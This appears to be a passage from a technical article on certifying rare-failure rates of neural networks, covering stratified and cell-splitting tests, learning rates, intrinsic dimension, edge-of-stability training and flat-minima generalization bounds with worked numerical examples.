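In *Extensible grids* (2014), He and Owen proved this rate for cells cut from Hilbert's space-filling curve, a continuous curve that passes through every point of the cube. Cutting the curve into $n$ equal pieces works for any $n$, whereas the number of cells in an ordinary ten-dimensional grid must be a tenth power, such as 1,024 or 59,049. The proof requires that a thin shell around the set's boundary have a volume roughly proportional to its thickness. *Asymptotic Normality of Extensible Grid Sampling* (2017) points out that all convex sets in the cube meet this condition, because their surface area is at most the cube's, $2d$.

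Compared with plain sampling, stratification reduces the error by a factor of $n^{1/(2d)}$, ignoring constants. With a million samples, this factor is 10 in three dimensions and 2 in ten dimensions. In 784 dimensions, the error falls by less than 1%.

When failures are rare, the gain also appears only at large sample sizes. Until some cells lie entirely inside the failure set, every cell containing failures is a boundary cell. A cube-shaped failure set is sure to contain a whole cell only if it is at least twice as wide as the cells, which means the expected number of failures, $np$, is at least $2^d$. In ten dimensions that is about 1,000 expected failures, far more than a simple upper bound requires.

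A tester who knows $L$ can combine cell splitting with random tests. After a few rounds of splitting, the tester draws 3 million inputs at random but runs the model only on those in uncertain cells, since inputs in cells labelled "outside" cannot fail. If none of them fails and no cell is labelled "inside", $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. With the most favourable constants the assumptions allow, $C = K = 1$, six rounds in three dimensions use at most 10,920 evaluations and leave 1/64 of the probability uncertain. About 47,000 of the random inputs then have to be run, for a total of 58,000 evaluations instead of 3 million. In ten dimensions, two rounds are best, for a total of about 1.3 million evaluations. In 784 dimensions, the first round alone would take $2^{784} \approx 10^{236}$ evaluations, so the tester should skip splitting.

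### Learning where the failures are

An engineer who wants to repair a model may try to learn the whole function $g$, often from noisy scores, for example because a language model's output varies from run to run. With noisy scores, the classical rate for functions of smoothness $s$ is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) also showed that requiring accuracy at every input, instead of on average, only replaces $n$ with $n/\log n$ in this rate.

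Bumps explain this rate too. Divide the cube into cells of side $h$ and let each cell either contain a bump or not. A function of smoothness $s$ can fit bumps of height about $h^s$ into such cells. Roughly $nh^d$ of the samples fall in each cell, so averaging them reduces noise of size $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The bumps stay hidden as long as

$$h^s \lesssim \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nh^d}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h \lesssim \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{1/(2s+d)}.$$

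At the largest such $h$, any method has to guess which cells contain bumps, and it is wrong about a fixed share of them. Each wrong guess causes a squared error of about $h^{2s}$, which is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) uses these steps in a proof and makes the guessing step rigorous with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that limits how reliably anyone can tell which of many functions produced the data. In that paper, the learner already has a fixed black-box prediction of the function and only has to learn the correction, but the correction can contain bumps that are just as hard to detect.

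With $s = 2$, halving the typical error takes about 11 times as many samples in three dimensions, 128 times in ten and $2^{52}$ times in a hundred.

The main obstacle is that, even when scores are exact, the score can have a bump in any cell the tester has not queried. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) uses this to bound the number of queries that any deterministic algorithm needs to find where a function crosses a given level. For Lipschitz functions and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in the score, the number grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^d$. The exponent is $d$ rather than $d-1$ because an isolated spike anywhere in the cube counts as part of the answer, even if its probability is negligible.

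The constant in such a bound can determine whether the bound is useful. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and ten dimensions, the constant in the paper's main proof gives a lower bound of 0.16 queries, which is no constraint. Using sharp spikes instead of smooth bumps gives a larger constant, also given in the paper, which raises the bound to about $9 \times 10^{10}$ queries.

### Fewer dimensions than pixels

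All of these rates assume that the data can appear anywhere in the cube. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) studies data confined to a smaller set. It measures the set's size by its Minkowski dimension, which is $m$ if covering the set with balls of radius $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-m}$ balls. The set need not be smooth. For example, the Koch curve, a jagged fractal in the plane, has dimension 1.26.

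They proved that a neural network fitted by least squares reaches a mean squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+m)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no estimator has a better worst-case rate. The intrinsic dimension $m$ replaces the ambient dimension $d$ in the exponent. The proof reverses the bump argument by having the network approximate the function separately in each small cube that contains data, and there are only about $h^{-m}$ such cubes.

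For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, three methods of estimating $m$ gave 13, 29 and 37. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the estimates ranged from 9 to 28. Reaching a typical error of 0.1 with $s = 2$ takes about $10^{(4+m)/2}$ samples, again ignoring constants. On MNIST that is $4 \times 10^8$ samples for the lowest estimate of $m$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ for the highest. Both are far smaller than the $10^{394}$ needed for the full 784 dimensions, but they differ by a factor of nearly a trillion, and even the lower one is thousands of times the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

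The ambient dimension also remains in the constants. Nakada and Imaizumi's bound on the number of weights the network needs includes a factor of $d^m$, which is about $10^{38}$ for $d = 784$ and $m = 13$. And the theorem applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss in its class, which gradient descent may not find.

Their experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. Networks trained on artificial 128-dimensional data learned faster when the data's intrinsic dimension was 4 or 16 than when it was 64 or 100. They also added random noise of increasing dimension to MNIST images and measured how quickly the test error fell with the number of training images, $n$. The error fell as $n^{-0.20}$ without noise and as $n^{-0.16}$ with 100-dimensional noise. These exponents are rough because the largest training set had only 500 images.

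Low intrinsic dimension does little to help obtain guaranteed bounds on $p$. Data on a thin set have no bounded density in the cube, so Bernard and colleagues' first assumption fails. Splitting cells within the set instead would require describing it with $m$ coordinates, and nobody has such a description for photographs. Even with one, a width of $10^{-6}$ would take about $10^{72}$ evaluations for $m = 13$.

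### Lipschitz constants of large networks

Everything that relies on labelled cells also needs a valid value of $L$, which is simple to get for a neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a fixed nonlinear function, so it can stretch distances by at most the matrix's largest stretching factor (its spectral norm) times the nonlinear function's steepest slope. By the chain rule, the whole network can stretch distances by at most the product of these limits over all layers, so that product is a valid $L$. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar use the same product to explain why training signals fade in deep networks and why many theoretical guarantees become empty as depth grows.

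The product is a valid bound but usually a very loose one. Fifty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 2 give a bound of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The network reaches this bound only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the earlier layers stretched most. Spectral norms use straight-line distance, while the cell-splitting algorithm uses the largest change in any coordinate. For 784 pixels, converting between the two can multiply the bound by $\sqrt{784} = 28$.

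Overestimating $L$ keeps the bound valid but requires more evaluations. If the assumed constant is $a$ times the true one, the number of evaluations needed for a given width grows by a factor of about $a^d$, so a tenfold overestimate in ten dimensions multiplies it by about ten billion. Developers could keep the product of the layers' factors small by holding each factor below 1, but this makes training difficult. With factors of 0.9, the signal used to update the first layer shrinks to about 0.5% of its strength over fifty layers.

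The algorithm needs an upper bound on $L$, but measuring the network's slope at sampled inputs gives only a lower bound, even with many samples. If the samples missed a steep bump, the algorithm would label cells that contain failures as safe. Searching for the steepest point in a high-dimensional cube has the same problem as searching for the failures themselves.

It is unclear what the constant would mean for a language model. The inputs are sequences of discrete symbols, not points that fill a cube, and inserting the word "not" can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. The vectors that represent the symbols could serve as continuous inputs, but most points between them correspond to no text, and each vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Random tests avoid this problem because they need neither a distance between inputs nor a score that varies smoothly.

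## How a flat minimum limits the function a network computes

In networks with one hidden layer, flatness (low sharpness) restricts how much the output can bend, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can change. The restriction from flatness is strong where there are many training points and vanishes where there are none.

### Why large steps exclude sharp minima

The limit of $2/\eta$ on the curvature of a parabola carries over to many parameters, because the same argument applies along each direction separately. Near a minimum $\theta^*$ with Hessian $H$, the gradient is approximately $H(\theta - \theta^*)$, so one step gives

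$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (I - \eta H)(\theta_t - \theta^*).$$

If we take the eigenvectors of $H$ as coordinate axes, each step multiplies the $i$-th coordinate by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the matching eigenvalue. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so this factor never exceeds 1, and it is below $-1$ exactly when $\lambda_i > 2/\eta$. A single eigenvalue above $2/\eta$ is enough to drive the parameters away from the minimum, however flat the other directions are. The condition that no eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$ is called linear stability.

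Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 shrinks the distance to the minimum along both axes. With a step size of 0.11, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $-1.2$ along the steep axis and by $0.89$ along the flat one. After 50 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of about 9,000 along the steep axis and fallen by a factor of about 340 along the flat one. With Polyak momentum, where each step carries over a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one, the threshold rises to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, so the common choice $\beta = 0.9$ nearly doubles the sharpness that a given step size allows.

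### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues measured what happens in real networks, whose loss is not a parabola. The sharpness tended to rise during training while it was below $2/\eta$. When it crossed $2/\eta$, the parameters began to oscillate with growing amplitude, as the calculation predicts, but training did not diverge. The loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods, and the sharpness stayed at $2/\eta$ or just above it. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

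In one of their runs, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons was trained on 5,000 small photographs with $\eta = 0.01$. About 215 steps after the sharpness crossed $2/\eta = 200$, the swings grew large enough to make the loss spike, and then the loss began falling again. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes the recovery to the cubic terms of the loss, which the parabola leaves out. Damian and colleagues had proved that these terms create feedback that lowers the sharpness near $2/\eta$.

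Sharpness depends more on the step size than on any general tendency of gradient descent towards flat solutions. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. In an image network they trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. They state that they do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalization.

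These experiments computed every step from the whole training set, which developers almost never do. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Measuring it directly in large language models takes too much computation, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs less and shows the same rise and levelling off. Cai (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, adapted the definition to the optimizers that language models use and studied models of up to 787 million parameters. The edge of stability was common, but it disappeared when the batches were too small or the step size had become small enough, for example after developers reduced it late in training. This matters for assurance because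 people use the model from the end of training, when a small $\eta$ permits a high sharpness.

### From sharpness to a weighted sum over neurons

The theorem of Liang and colleagues concerns networks with one hidden layer of $K$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \max(0,\; w_k \cdot x - b_k) + \beta.$$

Neuron $k$ fires on an input $x$ when $w_k \cdot x > b_k$, and otherwise contributes nothing. The inputs on which it fires are those on one side of a plane. This plane is perpendicular to the unit vector $u_k = w_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$ and lies at distance $t_k = b_k/\lVert w_k\rVert$ from the origin, measured along $u_k$. Beyond the plane, the size of the neuron's contribution grows in proportion to the distance from it, at the rate $a_k = |v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert$. The network's output is therefore linear between these planes, and $a_k$ is how much its slope changes at the $k$-th one.

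The training loss is half the mean squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2n}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, and all training inputs lie within distance $R$ of the origin. The theorem is then

$$\sum_{k} a_k\, g(u_k, t_k) \;\le\; \frac{\text{sharpness}}{2} - \frac12 + (R+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

The left side is the network's weighted variation norm. It adds up the bends, each multiplied by a weight $g$ that depends on where the bend lies relative to the training data. At a stable minimum, the first term on the right is at most $1/\eta$. For example, with $\eta = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and a training loss of zero, the weighted sum of the bends cannot exceed 9.5. Larger steps lower this limit, and the number of neurons does not affect it.

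To define $g$, let $X$ be a training input that we pick at random, and let

$$\tilde g(u,t) = \mathbb{P}(X\cdot u > t)^2 \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}[X\cdot u - t \mid X\cdot u > t] \;\cdot\; \sqrt{1 + \lVert \mathbb{E}[X \mid X\cdot u > t]\rVert^2}.$$

The first factor is the square of the share of training inputs on which the neuron fires. It is 1/4 for a neuron that fires on half of them and one in a million for one that fires on one in a thousand. The second factor is the average distance of those inputs from the plane. The third is between 1 and $\sqrt{1+R^2}$, so it makes little difference.

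The weight $g(u,t)$ is the smaller of $\tilde g(u,t)$ and $\tilde g(-u,-t)$, the values for the two sides of the plane. It is the smaller value because $\max(0,z) = z + \max(0,-z)$, so a neuron that fires on nearly every training input equals a linear function, which has no bend, plus a neuron that faces the other way and fires on the few remaining inputs. A bend therefore has a large weight only when plenty of training inputs lie on both sides of it. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) interprets $g$ as a measure of how hard it is for gradient descent to place a neuron at a given position.

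### Why the weight has this form

The proof explains the squared probability. The Hessian of the squared loss is the sum of two matrices:

$$H = \frac1n \sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\mathsf T} \;+\; \frac1n \sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla^2 f(x_i),$$

where the derivatives are with respect to the network's parameters. The largest eigenvalue of the first matrix is at least the squared length of the average gradient, because a mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean.

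Suppose a neuron fires on a share $P$ of the training inputs, at an average distance $m$ beyond its plane, and let $c$ be the length of the average of those inputs. The average derivative with respect to the output weight $v_k$ is $\lVert w_k\rVert P m$. The average derivatives with respect to $w_k$ and $b_k$ together have length $|v_k|\,P\sqrt{1+c^2}$. Since $A^2 + B^2 \ge 2AB$, the neuron adds at least

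$$2\,|v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert\, P^2 m \sqrt{1+c^2} = 2\,a_k\,\tilde g(u_k,t_k)$$

to the squared length. The output bias $\beta$, whose derivative is always 1, adds another 1. The second matrix can lower the sharpness by at most $2(R+1)\sqrt{2L}$, and rearranging gives the theorem. The probability appears twice because both sets of derivatives are zero wherever the neuron does not fire.

### How the weight falls near the edge of the data

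For inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, Liang and colleagues show that $g$ falls in proportion to $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$ as the plane approaches the edge. The neuron then fires only on the thin cap that the plane cuts from the ball. The cap's share of the volume shrinks as $(1-|t|)^{(d+1)/2}$. Squaring this share gives the power $d+1$, and multiplying by the average distance from the plane adds one more.

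For a plane at $|t| = 0.9$, the table gives this formula's value and the exact weight from the definition of $g$. It also gives the weight of a plane through the centre.

| Dimension $d$ | Cap's share of the ball | $(1-\lvert t\rvert)^{d+2}$ | Exact $g$ at $\lvert t\rvert = 0.9$ | Exact $g$ at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | $10^{-3}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.14 |
| 10 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.06 |
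| 100 | $1.7 \times 10^{-38}$ | $10^{-102}$ | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | 0.02 |

The formula omits a constant that depends on the dimension and is about $10^{24}$ in 100 dimensions, but this does not change the conclusion. With the limit of 9.5 from the earlier example, the size of a single bend at the centre of a ten-dimensional ball is at most about 160. At $|t| = 0.9$ the limit is about two trillion, which is no limit in practice.

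In high dimension, most of the data lies near the edge of the ball. The share of the ball that lies more than 0.9 from the centre is 10% in one dimension, 65% in ten and 99.997% in a hundred. Each cap is tiny, but a plane can cut one off in a great many directions.

These weights also assume unlimited training inputs. With a finite training set, many caps contain no training inputs, and $g$ is zero for those caps.

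### A neuron that never fires in training

If a neuron fires on none of the training inputs, and none of them lies exactly on its plane, it contributes zero to the output at every training input. This stays true under small changes to $w_k$ and $b_k$, whatever the neuron's output weight. All first and second derivatives of the training loss that involve this neuron are therefore zero. It adds $d+2$ rows and columns of zeros to the Hessian, which leave the largest eigenvalue unchanged. Its output weight can be arbitrarily large without changing the training loss, the gradient or the sharpness.

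The difference can be large on new inputs. Suppose the network is otherwise perfect, an output counts as a failure when it is off by more than 1, and the idle neuron has $a_k = 10^6$. Then the network fails on every input more than a millionth of a unit beyond the plane.

How bad this can be depends on how much probability a half-space can hold without containing any of $n$ training inputs. For a half-space that someone fixed before seeing the data, the rule of three gives a limit of $3/n$. But training positions the planes after seeing the data, which calls for a uniform guarantee. Planes can divide $n$ points in roughly $n^d$ ways, and a half-space of probability $q$ is empty with probability of about $e^{-qn}$. The product $n^d e^{-qn}$ becomes small only when $q$ exceeds about

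$$\frac{d \ln n}{n}.$$

With a million training inputs in ten dimensions, this is $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, about 46 times the limit for a fixed half-space. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels it is 0.14, so a single idle neuron could, in the worst case, corrupt the output on about one input in seven. These figures are rough upper limits, and many distributions will have smaller gaps. But a gap can be close to the worst case when there are at most $d$ training inputs and they are linearly independent. We can then solve $u \cdot x_i = -1$ for a vector $u$, and the half-space $u \cdot x > 0$ contains none of the training inputs. If the distribution is symmetric about the origin, that half-space holds half of the probability.

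Testing on new inputs would very likely reveal such a neuron. If the empty half-space holds $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of the probability, a sample of 30,000 inputs has about a 98% chance of including at least one from it.

Gradient descent does not change a neuron while it is idle, so its weights stay where random initialization or earlier training left them. An output weight of a billion is unlikely because starting values are usually modest, not because the minimum is flat. The effect also does not require neurons to be completely idle, since Liang and colleagues build their worst-case lower bound from many neurons that each fire in one small cap.

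### The favourable case of one dimension

Flatness limits the function much more effectively when the input is a single number, because an interval has only two ends. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved the one-dimensional form of the theorem a year before the general one. Earlier results of this kind had assumed that the network fits every training label exactly. Qiao and colleagues dropped that assumption and showed that it conflicts with flatness when the labels are noisy. In their example, any network that passes through all $n$ noisy labels has a sharpness of at least order $n^2$, so gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot stay at such a solution once $n$ is large.

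In one dimension, the weighted sum of the bends is the integral of $|f''(x)|\,g(x)$. For evenly spread inputs, $g$ stays above a positive constant on the middle two-thirds of the range, so flatness limits the total bending there. Qiao and colleagues proved that if the network's weights are bounded and it fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, the mean squared error on this interior shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate for functions with limited total bending. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) demonstrates the effect with 1,000 neurons and 30 noisy points. As the step size increases from 0.01 to 0.5, the fitted curve has fewer and fewer linear pieces.

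The faster rate applies only away from the ends of the interval. Liang and colleagues proved that over the whole interval, no method can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ for functions that obey the flatness bound. Ignoring constants, reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 takes about 320 samples in the interior and 10,000 over the whole interval.

Even in one dimension, the result also depends on the squared loss. Most classifiers train with the logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy, which becomes almost constant once a prediction is correct and confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, used this to construct arbitrarily flat networks that fit any set of labels, including random ones. If the network's score has size $\gamma$ in favour of the given label at each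 of $n$ evenly spaced points, the sharpness is at most of order $(n^2\gamma + 1)e^{-\gamma}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 50$ this is about $10^{-14}$. Very low sharpness may therefore mean only that a classifier is confident about its training data. Qiao and Wang recovered near-optimal rates in the region between the outermost uncertain predictions by also assuming that the network already predicts reasonably well. They also proved that limiting the size of the weights rules out this kind of overfitting.

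### Why weight decay reaches idle neurons

Weight decay is a standard way to keep weights small. It adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so each step of gradient descent also multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. This happens whether or not the neuron fires, and for an idle neuron it is the only change. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 0.999 per step, so an idle neuron's output weight of a million falls to 1 in about 14,000 steps.

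The effect on the function follows from the same inequality as the flatness theorem. The penalty on one neuron satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(v_k^2 + \lVert w_k\rVert^2\big) \;\ge\; |v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert = a_k,$$

so a limit on the total penalty also limits the plain sum of the bends, $\sum_k a_k$. This is the weighted variation norm with $g$ equal to 1 everywhere. A bend in an empty region counts for as much as one in the middle of the data.

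Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 neurons with and without weight decay on 512 noisy samples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With $\eta = 0.9$ and no weight decay, the sharpness stayed near $2/\eta \approx 2.2$, each neuron fired on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was 1.105, roughly the variance of the noise. With weight decay and $\eta = 0.01$, all neurons remained active and the error was 0.055. The two runs also differed in step size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of weight decay. But the smaller step size allows a sharpness of up to 200, so a stricter limit on sharpness cannot explain the better result.

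For networks with small weights, the generalization gap shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, so weight decay avoids the curse of dimensionality, but it is a poor substitute for testing when failures are rare. Suppose again that a failure is an error of more than 1. The failure rate is then at most the mean squared error, so a network that fits its training data perfectly has a failure rate no larger than its generalization gap. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to $10^{-6}$ would take $10^{24}$ training examples, whereas a fresh test needs 3 million inputs without a failure.

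## How much failure a flat network can hide between its training points

An idle neuron can spoil a network's output beyond a plane without changing its sharpness. Liang and colleagues combined many rarely firing neurons to prove a limit on what flatness can guarantee. When inputs are spread evenly over a ball, some flat networks with one hidden layer fit all their training data perfectly, yet nobody can tell from that data whether they are right on a certain share of new inputs. This share shrinks with more training data, but much more slowly as the dimension grows.

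### The two theorems

Suppose the inputs fill the unit ball in $d$ dimensions evenly, and consider all stable networks (sharpness at most $2/\eta$) whose outputs stay between $-M$ and $M$, with labels in the same range. Write $R(f)$ for a network's mean squared error on the whole input distribution and $\hat R(f)$ for its mean squared error on the $n$ training examples. The first theorem is that, with high probability,

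$$\sup_{f\ \text{stable}} \big|R(f) - \hat R(f)\big| \;\le\; C\, n^{-1/(2d+2)},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $M$ and $\eta$ and includes logarithmic factors in $n$. The supremum covers all stable networks at once, so this is a uniform guarantee. A revision of the paper weakens the rate slightly, to $n^{-1/(2d+4)}$.

The second theorem is about every possible way of estimating $R(f)$ from the training data, not only about the training loss. For any such estimate $\tilde R(f)$ and any step size below 2, there is a data distribution with

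$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f\ \text{stable}} \big|R(f) - \tilde R(f)\big|\Big] \;\ge\; c\, M^2\, n^{-2/(d+1)},$$

where $c$ depends only on $d$. No correction to the training loss, however clever, can avoid this.

In ten dimensions, the upper bound shrinks as $n^{-0.04}$ and the lower bound as $n^{-0.18}$, and the true rate is somewhere between them. In eight or more dimensions, the lower bound shrinks more slowly than the $n^{-1/4}$ rate for networks with small weights. In seven or fewer it doesn't, so the theorems don't show whether flatness alone does as well as weight decay.

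If a failure is again an error of more than 1, a network with zero training loss and a gap of at most 0.1 fails on at most 10% of inputs. The table gives the number of training examples needed for such a gap, ignoring constants, and the number of fresh test examples needed to establish the same limit on the failure rate.

| Basis of the bound | $d=3$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness, at least (lower bound) | 100 | $3 \times 10^5$ | $3 \times 10^{50}$ |
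| Flatness, enough (revised upper bound) | $10^{10}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{204}$ |
| Small weights, enough | $10^4$ | $10^4$ | $10^4$ |
| Fresh test with no failures | 30 | 30 | 30 |

### Where the upper bound comes from

The proof of the upper bound gives up on inputs near the surface of the ball. In a shell of thickness $r$, a network may do anything between $-M$ and $M$, but the shell has a probability of only about $dr$. Any plane that reaches the core inside the shell has a weight $g$ of at least about $r^{d+2}$. The flatness limit on the weighted sum of the bends therefore also limits their plain sum, although the limit is $1/r^{d+2}$ times as large. Standard results for networks with a limited plain sum then bound the gap in the core by about

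$$r^{-d(d+2)/(2d+3)}\; n^{-(d+3)/(4d+6)}.$$

A thinner shell reduces the error near the surface and increases the bound for the core. The two are the same size at $r = n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, which gives the original rate.

The revised rate accounts for $g$ coming from a finite training set. This makes $g$ differ from its value for unlimited data by up to about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the argument works only if $r^{d+2}$ is larger than that. Ignoring constants, $r$ must then be at least $n^{-1/(2d+4)}$.

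### One neuron in each cap

The lower bound uses neurons at the surface, where the upper bound gives up. Pick a small number $\varepsilon$. For a unit vector $u$, the plane $u \cdot x = 1 - \varepsilon^2$ cuts a cap of height $\varepsilon^2$ from the ball. The neuron

$$\Phi_u(x) = \varepsilon^{-2}\max\big(0,\; u\cdot x - (1-\varepsilon^2)\big)$$

is zero outside this cap and rises steadily inside it, reaching a height of 1 at the tip.

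The cap is $\varepsilon^2$ high and roughly $\varepsilon$ wide in each of the other $d-1$ directions, so its volume is of order

$$\varepsilon^2 \cdot \varepsilon^{d-1} = \varepsilon^{d+1}.$$

It covers an area of order $\varepsilon^{d-1}$ on the sphere, which leaves room for about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ caps that don't overlap. Call their number $N$, and give each cap's neuron a sign $s_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$:

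$$f_s(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j\,\Phi_j(x).$$

There are $2^N$ such functions, one for each choice of signs. The caps are disjoint, so at most one neuron fires on any input and the output stays between $-1$ and $1$.

The bumps that make smooth functions hard to learn could sit anywhere in the cube, but for a flat network their location matters. A bump in the middle of the ball has to fall back to zero on every side, so the network must bend along planes that pass through the bulk of the data, where flatness tightly limits bending. A bump at the surface needs only one plane, because the ball ends on the other side of the bump.

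### Why the sum is flat

Suppose $f_s$ is the true function, the labels contain no noise, and a network computes $f_s$ exactly. Its training loss is zero, so only the first of the Hessian's two matrices remains, the one built from the gradients $\nabla f(x_i)$.

On a training input in cap $j$, the derivatives with respect to that neuron's parameters have a squared length of at most

$$\lVert w_j\rVert^2\varepsilon^4 + 2v_j^2.$$

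The function fixes only the product $|v_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert = \varepsilon^{-2}$. With $|v_j| = 2^{-1/4}$ and $\lVert w_j\rVert = 2^{1/4}\varepsilon^{-2}$, the expression equals $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The output bias, whose derivative is 1 on every input, contributes 1 to the sharpness. No two neurons fire on the same input, so

$$\text{sharpness} \;\le\; 1 + 2.83\,\frac{k}{n},$$

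where $k$ is the largest number of training inputs in any one cap. If caps contain one training input on average, $k$ will rarely exceed ten. With a million training inputs the sharpness is then at most 1.00003, so all $2^N$ networks are stable for practically any step size below 2.

Liang and colleagues give a simpler calculation for the case where every neuron is idle. If the labels are all zero and the network fits them, the Hessian's only nonzero entry is the one for the output bias, and the sharpness is exactly 1.

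### Counting the empty caps

Choose $\varepsilon$ so that each cap has probability $1/n$, which makes $\varepsilon$ of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. The probability that a given cap contains none of the $n$ training inputs is

$$\left(1 - \frac1n\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

On average, then, 37% of the caps are empty. (Liang and colleagues also prove that a constant share is empty with high probability, by comparing the counts in the caps with independent Poisson variables.)

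Now suppose that someone tosses a fair coin for each sign before drawing any data. The training data are the same whichever sign an empty cap has, so that sign remains a fair coin toss after training. If an estimator outputs the function $\hat f$, its squared error on an empty cap, averaged over the two signs, is

$$\tfrac12\int(\hat f - \Phi_j)^2 + \tfrac12\int(\hat f + \Phi_j)^2 = \int \hat f^{\,2} + \int \Phi_j^2 \;\ge\; \int\Phi_j^2 .$$

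The best guess on an empty cap is therefore zero. The average of $\Phi_j^2$ over a thin cap is $8/((d+3)(d+5))$, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so $\int\Phi_j^2$ is of order $\varepsilon^{d+1}$. Adding up the empty caps gives an expected error of at least order

$$\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}\cdot\varepsilon^{d+1} = \varepsilon^2 \approx n^{-2/(d+1)}.$$

This is an average over all the sign patterns, so some pattern has an error at least this large. No learning method can avoid this, including methods that search for flat minima.

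The same caps limit how well anyone can estimate the risk of any network $f_s$ that fits the training data. If the true function has the same signs as the network in the empty caps, the network's mean squared error is zero. If the true function has the opposite sign in each empty cap, the error is $4\int\Phi_j^2$ summed over those caps. The training data are identical in both cases, so the estimate $\tilde R(f_s)$ is the same, and in one case it is wrong by at least half of that sum. The two cases are equally likely, which gives the second theorem for $M=1$. Multiplying every cap's height by $M$ gives the factor $M^2$.

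Liang and colleagues instead compare the zero function with a sum of neurons in the empty caps only, so they have to choose the second function after seeing the inputs. Tossing a coin for each cap beforehand avoids this and gives the same rate. For noisy labels, they use the standard pruned sign patterns and Fano's inequality to get a rate of $(\sigma^2/n)^{2/(d+1)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

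In three dimensions, with a million training inputs, a cap of probability $10^{-6}$ is about 0.00115 high. Around 1,570 such caps fit on the sphere without overlapping, and about 580 of them will contain no training inputs. A network with the wrong sign in all these empty caps still fits every training example. It is off by more than 1 wherever the correct neuron exceeds half its peak value, which happens in a quarter of each cap's volume. Its failure rate is therefore about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, or one input in 7,000.

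### What the hidden constants do

The theorem's lower bound contains an unspecified constant $c$ that depends on the dimension, so evaluating $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ without it can be very misleading. With a million training inputs in 100 dimensions, this expression is 0.76, which might suggest that a flat network can hide failures on three quarters of its inputs. Liang and colleagues give no numerical constants, but we can calculate them from the construction.

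Two losses grow exponentially with dimension. The first comes from keeping the caps disjoint. When no further cap fits on the sphere, doubling each cap's angular radius would cover the whole sphere, so small disjoint caps can always cover a share of at least about $2^{-(d-1)}$. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved in 1978 that in high dimensions the share is at most about $2^{-0.6(d-1)}$.

The second loss comes from converting squared error into failures. The part of a thin cap where the neuron exceeds half its peak value is a smaller cap, half as high, with $2^{-(d+1)/2}$ of the volume. That fraction is a quarter in three dimensions, about 2% in ten and less than $10^{-15}$ in a hundred.

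For a million training inputs and caps of probability $10^{-6}$, the construction gives these figures:

| Dimension | $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ | Disjoint caps that fit | Failure rate hidden in the empty caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | about 1,570 | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 10 | 0.08 | between 320 and 108,000 | between $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
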